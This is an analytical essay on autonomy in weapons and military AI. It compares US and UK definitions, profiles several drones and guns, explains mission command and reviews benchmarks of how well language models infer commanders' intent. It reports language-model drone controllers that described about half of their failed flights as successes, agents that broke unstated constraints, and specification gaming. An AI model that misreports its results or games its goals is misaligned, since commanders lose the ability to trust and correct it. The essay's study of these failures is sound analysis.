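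This definition comes close to the distinction between scripted systems and goal-specified autonomy, and it applies whether or not the system carries a weapon. The study treats planning software as "autonomy at rest", which works entirely in the virtual world, and vehicles and robots as "autonomy in motion". The definition is less helpful for borderline cases because it sets no threshold for how much a system must compose. For example, a planner that can arrange two actions in either order composes a course of action, though a very small one.

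### Can it select a target, or understand an order?

Governments need definitions of "autonomous" that they can apply to a particular weapon. The US Department of Defense gives its definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. For years the British definition was in military doctrine, including the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), which the ministry has since withdrawn. The two definitions share almost no words.

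| | US directive | UK doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| What it defines | An autonomous *weapon* system | An autonomous system, armed or not |
| Required ability | It can "select and engage targets" | It is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" |
| Result | An engagement | "Appropriate action to bring about a desired state" |
| Choice of method | Not mentioned | It decides on a course of action "from a number of alternatives" |
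| The person's part | "Without further intervention by an operator" | "Without depending on human oversight and control" |
| Predictability | Not mentioned | Predictable overall, though individual actions may not be |

The US and UK definitions are most alike in their wording on human oversight, which both allow. The US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, and the UK definition allows oversight as long as the system doesn't depend on it.

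The definitions differ in their use of the words "select" and "understanding". The US Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A very simple machine can do that. Understanding intent is much harder, because the machine has to grasp what the person giving the order is trying to achieve.

The US directive also defines autonomous weapons by capability but semi-autonomous weapons by intention. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that people intend to engage only the targets an operator has selected. A weapon that could choose its own targets, but whose owners always require an operator's approval, arguably fits both definitions. The approval rules go by intention, so a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the special review by senior officials as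 long as it has no mode in which its owners intend it to work autonomously.

Critics objected that the UK definition was so demanding that no existing weapon met it. The ministry itself said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all", and that it had no intention of developing any. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, points out that this promise did not constrain Britain, which could keep building weapons with more and more autonomy without any of them meeting the definition. A House of Lords committee on AI also wanted a definition closer to the ones other countries used, but the government rejected calls to change it.

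The ministry defined autonomy strictly to keep it distinct from automation, because manufacturers often described products as autonomous that British officers considered automated. That aim is sensible for a glossary, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the promise. By May 2018 the ministry was softening its position. A new concept note on teams of people and machines kept the old definition but added, according to Article 36, that "autonomy" is more useful as a relative term for how well a system can accomplish a task.

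An AI agent working from the river order does most of what the UK definition describes, so that standard no longer looks so remote. Whether the agent "understands" the order depends on the meaning of the word. Existing systems sometimes meet the standard if understanding means usually doing what the officer wanted, but there is no agreed way to check for something like a human grasp of purpose.

The US definition has a different gap, because it leaves out method. The directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and every system that is not itself a weapon, including planning software. Tan finds it unclear how to classify systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". Tan also suggests that in future the autonomy may lie mainly in the network that connects weapons, which a definition applied to one weapon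 at a time would miss.

The directive's purpose is to prevent weapons from attacking unintended targets, so it makes sense to start with who selects the target. Reviewers also examine part of the method. Before development begins, they check how a weapon selects and engages targets, and a substantial change to its algorithms or intended missions can trigger a new review. But this scrutiny applies only to systems that already meet the definition. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so the wording may change.

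### Five separate choices

A system's independence is easier to describe if each kind of choice gets its own score. Five cover most of what a goal-seeking system might decide:

- **Means:** which actions to take, in what order and with what equipment. At the river, this includes which drone goes to which post.
- **Sub-goals:** which ones to set, such as getting below the cloud.
- **Information sources:** which sensors, reports or databases to consult. The Defense Science Board imagined a computer that searches for signs of the spread of weapons of mass destruction and also decides which databases to search.
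- **Asking a person:** when to stop and check with someone.
- **The goal:** whether to keep pursuing the objective or adopt another one.

People can limit all five by time, area and reversibility. A river drone that picks the wrong post for an hour wastes only that hour, and it can fly back. The same freedom matters more if the drone may choose posts for a week, anywhere along the border. A missile that picks the wrong target cannot undo it. The US directive requires limits of time and area for weapons. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from its operator. No such rule covers reversibility, although it may matter most because it determines whether anyone can correct a mistake after noticing it.

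The table below applies these headings to four weapons and a planning agent. The Harpy is an Israeli drone, in use since the early 1990s, that finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys itself when it attacks them. A close-in defence gun protects a ship by tracking incoming missiles on radar and shooting them down, usually with only seconds in which to do it. The Altius 600 and 700 are drones made by the American company Anduril, whose software lets a group of them recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone made by STM. The planning agent is imaginary and drafts an air campaign for a commander's approval.

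"None" means people decided the matter in advance. "Narrow" means the system picks from options people defined, and "wide" means it can create its own. The scores are rough judgements based on public descriptions, and those for the Altius and the Kargu-2 rely largely on Tan.

| | Harpy | Ship defence gun | Altius | Kargu-2 | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow, but more than the Harpy | Narrow | Wide |
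| Sub-goals | None | None | Narrow: drones share out tasks | None known | Wide |
| Information sources | None | None | Narrow | None known | Wide |
| Asking a person | None: never asks | None: crew can stop it | None: must ask before a strike | Disputed | Wide, unless people fix the checkpoints |
| The goal | None | None | None | None | None, if it follows its order |
| Time | Hours | Seconds per attack | Hours | Minutes | Hours or days |
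| Area | Search area | Close to the ship | Set for the mission | Short range | No built-in limit |
| Reversible? | Not after impact | Not after a hit | Until the strike | Until the strike | Until someone carries out the plan |
| US definition | Arguably meets it | Meets it, under supervision | Reportedly used as semi-autonomous | Disputed | Not covered |
| UK definition | No | No | No | No | Arguable |

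The Harpy operates alone but scores "none" for asking a person, because it doesn't decide when to ask. Its designers decided that it would never ask. The Altius doesn't decide either, because its operators are required to approve each strike. An agent that stops work to ask about a contradiction it has noticed in its orders makes a choice that neither weapon can make.

The ship's gun meets the US definition because it can pick out and shoot at a missile without anyone pressing a button, but it decides little else and stays on the ship. The definition alone would put it in the same class as a weapon that hunts for targets over a whole province. The directive takes the gun's limits into account by exempting such guns from the special review if operators supervise them and they fire only at objects, to defend a crewed ship from attacks that are very fast or arrive in very large numbers.

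The Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can step in. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator who has to make the final decision to attack or abort. Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. The same drone could therefore belong in two different columns, depending on its settings and the rules of the unit that flies it, so a useful score has to state both.

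The Kargu-2 became famous because of a 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council on the civil war in Libya. The report described drones that attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without needing a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that these attacks were fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. In the table's terms, the two sides disagree about who selected the targets and whether the drone needed permission. They could agree that it had few ways to pursue its task. The dispute is hard to settle from wreckage or video because a drone can make the same final dive whether a person is steering it or it is steering itself.

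The planning agent is nearly the opposite of the four weapons, with a wide choice of method and no power to fire. It falls between levels 2 and 5 on the 1978 scale because a person approves the plan. Yet its choices may affect far more people than any of the gun's. Its best safeguard is reversibility, since the commander can discard the plan. That safeguard weakens if the staff start carrying out parts of the plan before they have checked the rest.

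A drawback of this kind of profile is that it doesn't rank systems. An official deciding which weapons need a special review wants a yes or a no, and the US definition gives one in most cases. The profile is more useful for then deciding what the reviewers should examine.

### The tanks that scatter

Even the yes-or-no test is hard to apply when the target changes during the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen. The US Department of Defense gives the example of "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class of target, or a particular model of tank, is not specific enough.

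Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

There is a case for letting them continue. The tanks are still the ones the operator chose, wherever they have gone. The directive requires a discrete group but doesn't require it to stay in one place. Perhaps an enemy should not be able to make a permitted attack forbidden just by scattering.

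However, the drones may be unable to tell which tanks those were. If they can recognise only the model, they will attack any tank of that model in the area. The directive rules out this kind of target description. Tan suggests that such a search would arguably break the link to the human judgement behind the original choice.

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the link weakens. Suppose the formation had N tanks, which scattered at speed v as soon as the aircraft spotted them. After a time t they could be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. If other tanks of the same model are spread evenly over the region, with ρ of them per square kilometre, and a drone is equally likely to come across any tank in the circle, the chance that the first one it finds was in the formation is

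P = N / (N + ρπ(vt)²)

If an operator chooses ten tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour, after 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were sighted. That circle has an area of about 314 square kilometres, almost twice the area that LOCAAS could search. If there is one other tank for every 20 square kilometres, the circle contains about 16 others, and the chance that a tank picked at random is one of the chosen ten is about 39%. If the sighting is only five minutes old, the radius is 2.5 kilometres, the circle contains about one other tank, and the chance is 91%. The area grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the expected number of other tanks in the circle.

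The other tanks might be enemy tanks too, and lawful targets, but nobody selected them. They could also be wrecks, tanks whose crews are surrendering, or friendly tanks, since opposing armies sometimes use the same model.

The directive counts a "fire and forget" homing missile as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. Its classification therefore depends partly on how recent the information about the target's location is, as well as on the missile's technology. A crew that fired the same missile at a position the enemy had left long ago would be letting it home in on whatever was there.

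By the same reasoning, the swarm can become more independent in mid-flight without any change to its software. It took off with its targets chosen, but once the tanks scatter it must work out which vehicles to attack. If another aircraft has tracked every tank since the first sighting, the operator's choice still holds and the drones can be told where each tank went. If not, the sensible reading of the directive is that the drones should break off the attack or ask the operator. But whether they must do so depends on the limits the commander intended, and a commander who allowed a search of 300 square kilometres may have left them free to continue. Under a limit of five minutes since the last confirmed sighting, the drones would have to ask the operator for a new decision, or fly home if the enemy is jamming the radio.

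## Commander's intent and what an order leaves unsaid

Whether the drones may hunt for the scattered tanks depends on what their commander intended, which a written order rarely covers in full. A human captain who has lost contact with headquarters, and whose orders no longer fit the situation, likewise has to work out what the commander would want. Most Western armies prepare for this with *mission command*, a doctrine in which leaders state the result they want and the reason for it, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. This is roughly goal-specified autonomy for people, and some researchers want to extend it to machines.

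### The Prussian origins

Mission command goes back to Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Reformers led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst, and later by August von Gneisenau, began to move the army away from rigid obedience to detailed orders. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857 to 1888, established the new approach throughout the army. Field regulations of 1869, which he partly wrote, directed senior commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary and to make the goal clear.

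At first, captains and lieutenants often had to fight fast-moving actions without detailed instructions, and this frequently ended in disaster because nobody had trained them to decide alone. The infantry drill regulations of 1888 tried to fix this by requiring commanders to give general directions about what to do and leave subordinates free to choose the means. Small Wars Journal calls these regulations the first formal adoption of mission command by any armed force. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy* says many Western armies took up the idea after the Second World War because they thought it explained the German successes early in that war.

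Decentralisation was important to the Prussian system, but it was not the only thing that made it work. An article from the US National Defense University's NDU Press (2020) criticises writers who want the US Army simply to push decisions as far down the chain of command as possible.

### Saying what, not how

The central document is the *commander's intent*, a short statement that subordinates fall back on when the plan no longer fits. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quote the Australian version, which covers an operation's "purpose, method and end state". For the river job it might read:

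- **Purpose:** give the brigade time to block the road before the enemy column reaches the town.
- **Method:** watch the crossing from our own bank.
- **End state:** at dawn, the brigade knows whether the column crossed, and when.

"Method" here means a broad approach. The statement contains no flight paths, in keeping with the Australian rule of "what not how".

This gives the drones much more information than the order "keep this crossing under observation until dawn". When fog closes post A, the purpose implies that an early warning from the roads leading to the river would also help. The end state implies that some drones must stay at the crossing anyway, because the brigade wants to know the time.

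Subordinates also consider the intent of commanders further up. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) explains that a brigade's staff considers the intent of both the division and corps commanders when it analyses its mission. The staff can then see what the brigade's task was for if that task stops making sense.

Doctrine attaches conditions to this freedom. Commanders and subordinates need mutual trust, which rests on proven competence, and a shared understanding of the problem, which the commander is responsible for creating. Subordinates must also show *disciplined initiative*, acting on their own when the situation demands it but staying within the intent. Australian doctrine treats this as a duty.

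Armies don't always live up to the doctrine. In an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis, US General Stephen Townsend says many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice can differ so much from what the doctrine promises.

### An argument from soldiers to machines

The case for commanding machines in this way has three premises:

1. Delegation works when the subordinate grasps the purpose of the order.
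2. Subordinates learn the limits that the order leaves out through shared training, law and culture.
3. A machine can acquire the same grasp.

The first premise is true but incomplete. The Prussian lieutenants may have understood what their generals wanted, but they still failed for lack of training. Delegation can also work without any grasp of purpose, which becomes essential only when something happens that the objective and constraints don't cover. The river planner moved a drone from post A to post E with no information about why the crossing mattered.

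The second premise describes human soldiers fairly well. A lieutenant with the river order would not put a lookout on a hospital roof, even though no officer would think to forbid it. But people learn such limits in several ways, and only some of them apply to software. A language model has probably read more military law than most lieutenants, but it has not spent years being corrected by a sergeant, and it has no career to lose or court martial to fear. So it may know a rule but lack the habits and incentives that lead people to follow it.

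That leaves the third premise, on which most of the disagreement turns.

### Meaningful human command

Much of the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons has used the phrase *meaningful human control*. Hepworth and colleagues, three of them at Australian universities and one at RAND Australia, define this as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. They would replace it with *meaningful human command*, in which the machine acts on its own within the bounds of a commander's intent. (They borrow the phrase from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who used it for instructions drawn up in advance, like those that patients leave about their medical care.)

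Critics of constant human supervision mainly object that it makes little sense for a machine bought to act alone. It also needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam or attack. Armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command, so a commander who delegates to a machine would remain accountable for the result, as with a human subordinate.

To show that the doctrine fits, they go through six principles of mission command and revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether machines can meet them.

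| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | The machine cannot trust people back, though a commander can have confidence in it |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | It can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent supplies goals and constraints to optimise within |
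| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders give the end state and leave out the steps |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | It can solve local problems nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate risks and compare them |

The last row seems too generous. A machine can calculate a risk, but it has nothing at stake, so it is still the commander who accepts the risk. The four upgrades from "yes and no" also rest partly on a story the researchers wrote themselves.

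In the story, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Nearby anti-aircraft weapons make a flight too dangerous, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an unmanned ground vehicle and gives it a spoken order. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one, which is partly hidden by trees. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey time, along with a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the order back and sets off.

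The vehicle soon slows down because it is raising dust. This adds 2% or 3%, so the vehicle only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails because it is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

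Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as the sort of initiative people would expect from a human subordinate. That is a reasonable reading, but the order gave no instruction for what to do if nobody answered. It also left unclear whether 5% was a hard limit or only the point at which the commander wanted to be consulted. If the commander had chosen 5% because friendly artillery was due to shell the valley shortly afterwards, the vehicle, with the same information, would have made the same choice and driven the soldier into the barrage. One more sentence in the order ("if you can't reach me, you may add up to 10%") would have removed the ambiguity.

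The story is fictional, so it illustrates what machine initiative might look like but is not evidence that any machine can be relied on for it. The researchers acknowledge that studies of shared understanding have so far covered only the human side, and that the machine's half is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

Annett and Giordano (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They hold that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent", so people must be able to step in at every level and must approve each engagement immediately beforehand. They accept that this takes time. But the works they cite for the claim about intent date from 2020, before today's language models, and experiments can help settle the question.

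### How well language models read orders

It helps to say first what would count as success. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a test. Let π(p) be the range of responses that a model gives to a prompt p, with their probabilities. The model understands intent if, for any two prompts,

π(p₁) = π(p₂) exactly when p₁ and p₂ express the same intent.

"Keep this crossing under observation until dawn" and "don't take your eyes off this crossing before sunrise" mean the same thing, so they should produce the same spread of flights. "Find out whether the column crosses tonight" should produce a different one, because the drones could return to base once the column had crossed. The paper concedes that this standard may be too strict, and few human staffs would meet it exactly.

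Engineers often use "intent" in a much narrower sense than commanders do. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) uses it to mean one of 13 permitted actions, such as "inspect" or "abort", and the software labels anything unclear as unknown. That is a sensible safeguard, but it has little to do with understanding the purpose of an order.

Models do well when the order is explicit, and they can also fill some gaps. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), a model interpreted simple commands to robots correctly about 93% of the time over 20 scenarios. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three models instructions for a building task from a speaker who left out details that the context supplied. The models filled in these details as the speaker meant between 89% and 98% of the time. With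 a second speaker, who meant everything literally, they still leaned towards the reading that seemed plausible in context, whereas a human staff officer learns how literally to take each commander.

Models have far more trouble with unstated limits. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests, each with requirements that the user left out. For instance, a user who asks a model to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want it to delete files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The test excluded any scenario that all the leading models passed, so the score understates how models would do on ordinary requests. Newer models would presumably score higher.

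The clearest comparison comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, who took 48 office and programming tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete. The others made the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or missing. Five models, each running in four different agent programs, attempted every version three times, which came to 20,160 runs. These are the results for three of the seven versions:

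| | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the goal was missing, most runs ended with the job unfinished, which the user would notice. The agents finished as often as before when the constraints were missing, but they almost always broke a rule. This test is partly unfair to the agents, because some rules were specific to the task, such as a ban on opening a certain profile, and a new employee might have broken them too. A careful employee might have asked, though, and the agents seldom did. The researchers estimated that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised compliance from 4.7% to only 9.4%.

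*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found something similar with agents that maintain computer systems. When instructions left the target unclear, the agents often acted on the wrong one, and hints about how far the damage might spread only weakly affected what they did.

None of these tasks was military. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to real military work. Most of the team works at Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon. They tested *mission analysis*, the step in which a staff reads its orders and states the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Military planners invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, including the order and the commander's guidance. They also wrote a list of 1,257 points that good briefs should get right. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model marked them. The best,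 Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the points.

Across the main runs, models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those they had to assemble from several places, and 33% of those they had to infer. They were good at passing on what the order said, scoring 72% on constraints and 66% on the higher commander's mission and intent. They scored lowest, 31%, on listing what the commander would still need to know before deciding.

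One of the crises is an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of killings in another. The brief contained all the facts but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the commander's approach.

About 60% of the failures were omissions like this, which a reader would not find by checking the brief for false statements. The models also made about four definite mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

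These scores are hard to judge because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. The word limit forced models to leave things out, and GPT-6 Astra did somewhat better without it. Four experienced planners who marked a sample also agreed only moderately. But every model scored lower on inferred points than on stated ones, and more reasoning time did not reliably help. This counts against the third premise, since commander's intent is supposed to help most on points the order does not cover.

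### Repeating the order back

Armies traditionally check for misreadings with a *back-brief*, in which subordinates explain the order to the commander before acting on it. The ground vehicle in the story gave one. Back-briefs should catch some errors by machines too, particularly a wrong target or a forgotten limit, but they won't show how the machine would handle a situation that neither it nor the commander has thought of.

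The commander also cannot assume that a machine's later reports are accurate. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had language models fly drones from plain-language orders in more than a thousand simulated flights. Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on one widely used autopilot. But the models reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. A message from the researchers' software had misled the model in 28 of those cases, and the other 34 were the model's own error.

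The researchers conclude that engineers should treat the model as an untrustworthy commander and enforce its limits with separate software. In 110 trials in which the drone was invited to leave its permitted zone, the models declined 48 times and the software blocked the other 62. This works for a boundary on a map, but nobody can yet write similar software to block any action that would appall the brigade commander.

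### Initiative or insubordination

An agent can also change an order in the course of carrying it out. It has to turn the intent into sub-goals, and it may pass some of these on to other agents, which Hepworth and colleagues expect commanders to allow. Each restatement can lose something. In another part of the Cuban brief, seven named governments became "willing regional partners", which is no use to an officer who has to telephone them. If each hand-off preserved the meaning 95% of the time, and nobody corrected the losses, an order would survive five hand-offs about 77% of the time. (An agent may also meet a sub-goal in a way that defeats its purpose, which is called specification gaming.)

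Richard and colleagues describe an imaginary system that coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. Under the heading "Initiative or insubordination", they consider that the system may have received new intelligence that justifies a change, or may have misread what the commander wanted. Responding to new intelligence is part of the system's purpose and misreading the commander is a serious fault, but the commander sees the same new list of priorities in both cases. Lower levels then reassign their units to match, so any misreading spreads before anyone has identified it.

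The same could happen at the river. At 2 a.m. all four drones leave the crossing and fly to a road junction. Their flight paths would be the same whether they had picked up signs that the column had turned away or the agent had taken "keep the crossing under observation" to mean "find the column".

A low error rate doesn't remove the problem, because good reasons to depart from an order are rare. Suppose there is a good reason on 5 nights in 100, and the agent always leaves on those nights. On the other 95 it misreads the order 2% of the time, so it leaves wrongly on about two. The officer then sees about seven departures, more than a quarter of which are mistakes, even though the agent acts correctly on 98% of nights.

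With a human subordinate, the officer would ask for an explanation and judge it against what they know of the person. An agent can explain itself too, but its explanation may be no more reliable than the mission reports. A better check is to replay the night in simulation with the signs of the turning column removed. An agent that left because of those signs should stay at the crossing, while one that misread the order would probably leave again. Since agents vary from run to run, the officer would need many replays, and the column may cross before they are finished.

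## Why fast-moving combat favours setting goals over writing scripts

The officer at the river has time to replay a puzzling night in simulation, even if the answer comes late. A ship's crew may have less than ninety seconds to stop an incoming missile. *Tempo* is the rate at which a force observes, decides and acts, compared with its opponent, and it is the basis of a common military argument for more independent machines. The argument has four premises:

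1. The side that acts sooner tends to win.
2. People are too slow, or too few, to make every decision.
3. The enemy can jam the radio links that connect people to their machines.
4. Situations change faster than anyone can write rules for them.

Only the premise that situations change supports letting a machine choose its own method. Speed, a shortage of people and jamming are reasons to automate, but a gun that follows a script can deal with all three.

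### Acting before the opponent

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, now known as the *OODA loop*. A pilot who completes the loop faster than an opponent keeps changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to it.

Suppose one pilot needs 10 seconds for each loop and the other needs 15. The slower pilot therefore acts on observations that are 15 seconds old, and the faster pilot has acted at least once since they were made. If software cuts the faster pilot's loop to 3 seconds, that pilot will act about five times in those 15 seconds.

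In 2002 an Air Force laboratory team proposed using Boyd's loop to measure autonomous aircraft, as Rebecca Grant recounted in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2014. The team reasoned that because the software would take over pilots' decisions, engineers could borrow the measures they already used for people. The loop is still the usual way to explain the military value of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges immediate policy attention to autonomous weapons but acknowledges a serious case for them, partly because AI can help a force complete the loop before its adversary does.

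A faster loop helps only if the orientation is right. A pilot who mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy gains nothing by acting sooner.

The need to react quickly is, by itself, a better argument for scripts than for goals. A script looks up its response, while a planner has to compare several plans and an AI agent may need seconds or minutes to reason about each step.

### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

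Some anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves so that the ship's radar cannot see them until they come over the horizon. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see a missile is roughly

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 4 metres, this gives about 27 kilometres. A missile that travels at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 90 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 30.

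The crew can't spend all that time deciding, because their interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and the crew takes 20 seconds to identify the threat and fire. The interceptor meets the slower missile almost 16 kilometres from the ship, and if it misses, the crew has more than 50 seconds left to try again. It meets the faster missile only 4.5 kilometres away, with 5 seconds left. If software fires after 2 seconds instead, the interceptor meets the faster missile 12.6 kilometres away, which leaves 14 seconds, probably enough for another shot.

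The speed of combat is a strong argument for automatic defence, but automatic defence doesn't require a machine that chooses its own method. The US Navy's Phalanx, a close-in defence gun, follows rules that engineers wrote. The US military also put Phalanx guns on land to protect its bases in Iraq, where they had made more than 100 intercepts by 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The problem is harder when ten missiles arrive together and the ship has six launchers. If each launcher can fire at any missile, there are a million (10⁶) ways to assign them. A planner could look for the assignment most likely to save the ship, but a simple rule, such as "take the nearest missile that no other launcher has taken", may do nearly as well and is much easier to test. Letting the system choose its method helps more when the missiles differ, some are decoys and the ship is short of interceptors.

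### How many vehicles one operator can run

The shortage of people matters even when each decision is fairly slow. Suppose a vehicle can work alone for a *neglect time* (NT) before it needs attention, and the operator then spends an *interaction time* (IT) on it. The largest number of vehicles that one operator can run is

N = NT/IT + 1

One operator can run four vehicles if each can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While the operator attends to one vehicle, the other three work alone. To run 40 vehicles that each need the same 30 seconds of attention, the operator would need each one to work alone for 39 × 30 = 1,170 seconds, or almost 20 minutes.

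Even four is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the vehicles take turns. If they need help at random times and for varying lengths of time, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 31 seconds for the operator. That delay may not matter much for a camera drone, but it would be fatal for a ship facing the faster missile.

Armed forces that want large numbers of drones need machines that people can leave alone for longer. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that experts expected faster data processing and direct links between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially once militaries deployed armed drones in swarms.

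A script can also provide a long neglect time. A drone that photographs twelve fixed points can fly for an hour without help if nothing unexpected happens. Each event the script doesn't cover shortens that time, because the drone either calls the operator or makes a mistake. The amount of operator time that goal-specified autonomy saves therefore depends on how often such events occur.

### Jammed radio links

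In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that carry commands to drones and pictures back to their pilots. A drone that depends on a continuous link can become useless just before it reaches its target. If the link has a 10% chance of failing in any minute, it has a 35% chance of lasting a ten-minute flight, but only a 4% chance of lasting half an hour.

One remedy for a lost link is to put some of the guidance on board the drone. If the link fails during the last 500 metres, a drone flying at 25 metres per second has to guide itself for 20 seconds. Software can do this by keeping the pilot's chosen target in the centre of the picture. The drone then does much the same job as a homing missile, and people can write the steering rule in advance.

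Another way to counter jamming is to keep the human pilot but replace the radio link. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission. But it shows that armies can respond to jamming by improving the link as well as by building drones that operate without one.

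A longer interruption is harder to handle with a simple rule. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Grant noted that the Reaper drones over Afghanistan had relied on satellite links in fairly safe skies. A more capable enemy could disrupt those links, and an aircraft on its own in defended airspace might have to decide how to use its sensors as the weather and the mission's priorities changed. When Grant wrote, the Pentagon's unmanned systems became truly automatic only briefly and in extreme circumstances, such as a lost link.

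An aircraft that loses its communications link can follow a script that takes it home, which is reasonable if the mission can wait. If the mission can't wait and the aircraft's orders no longer fit the situation, a person or system on board has to find another way to complete the mission.

### Rules that nobody has time to write

The fourth premise is about how long it takes to repair a script. The programmers at the river could add a rule for fog the next morning, but a force with 40 drones may not have that long. Suppose each drone meets a situation that its script doesn't cover once every ten flying hours. Across the fleet, this happens every 15 minutes. If programmers need two hours to write, test and load a new rule, the fleet will have met seven or eight more such situations by the time they finish.

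Some gaps in the script will have the same solution, and the script will improve as programmers fill them, but an enemy can create new ones. Once it learns that the drones turn back at the first sign of jamming, it can switch on a jammer whenever it wants them to leave. The programmers then have to change a rule that was working as they intended.

Davidovic gives an example from data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors. A radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles per hour, while a camera system measures it at 38. A conventional system needs a hand-written rule for reconciling those two types of sensor, or it may show the vehicle as two. With 24 types of sensor, there are 276 pairs to reconcile, and the right rule for each pair may also depend on the weather or terrain. An AI agent could use the context to work out that both readings probably come from the same vehicle,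 seen from different angles and with different delays.

A goal works better than a script when the situation changes, as with the fog at the river, but only if the system can take account of the change.

Even if the script will fail, the machine's own choice could be worse than an unhelpful but safe default, such as flying home or waiting for instructions. The case for letting it choose is strongest when nobody can send instructions in time and doing nothing would have serious consequences. The case is fairly weak for a camera drone that could land and try again tomorrow.

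### Hill and Gerras on the human bottleneck

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, have made one of the fullest arguments for machines that decide without human approval. In the second essay of a three-part series, they argue that a person with good judgement can still damage a fast system by being part of it. They therefore dispute the standard American view that, because people and AI have different strengths, the two will do better together than apart.

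They expect the damage to happen in three stages. First, sensors, autonomous vehicles and networks produce more decisions, and make them more complex and urgent. Then a backlog builds up for the people who have to approve those decisions. Finally, those people take shortcuts to clear it.

Hill and Gerras describe three such shortcuts. An officer can approve recommendations in bundles without looking at each one, or accept whatever the AI proposes. An officer can also change the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions itself. In each case, the armed forces still claim to have a human in the loop, but the machine makes the decisions. A system designed to work alone might be safer than one that relies on human checks nobody really carries out.

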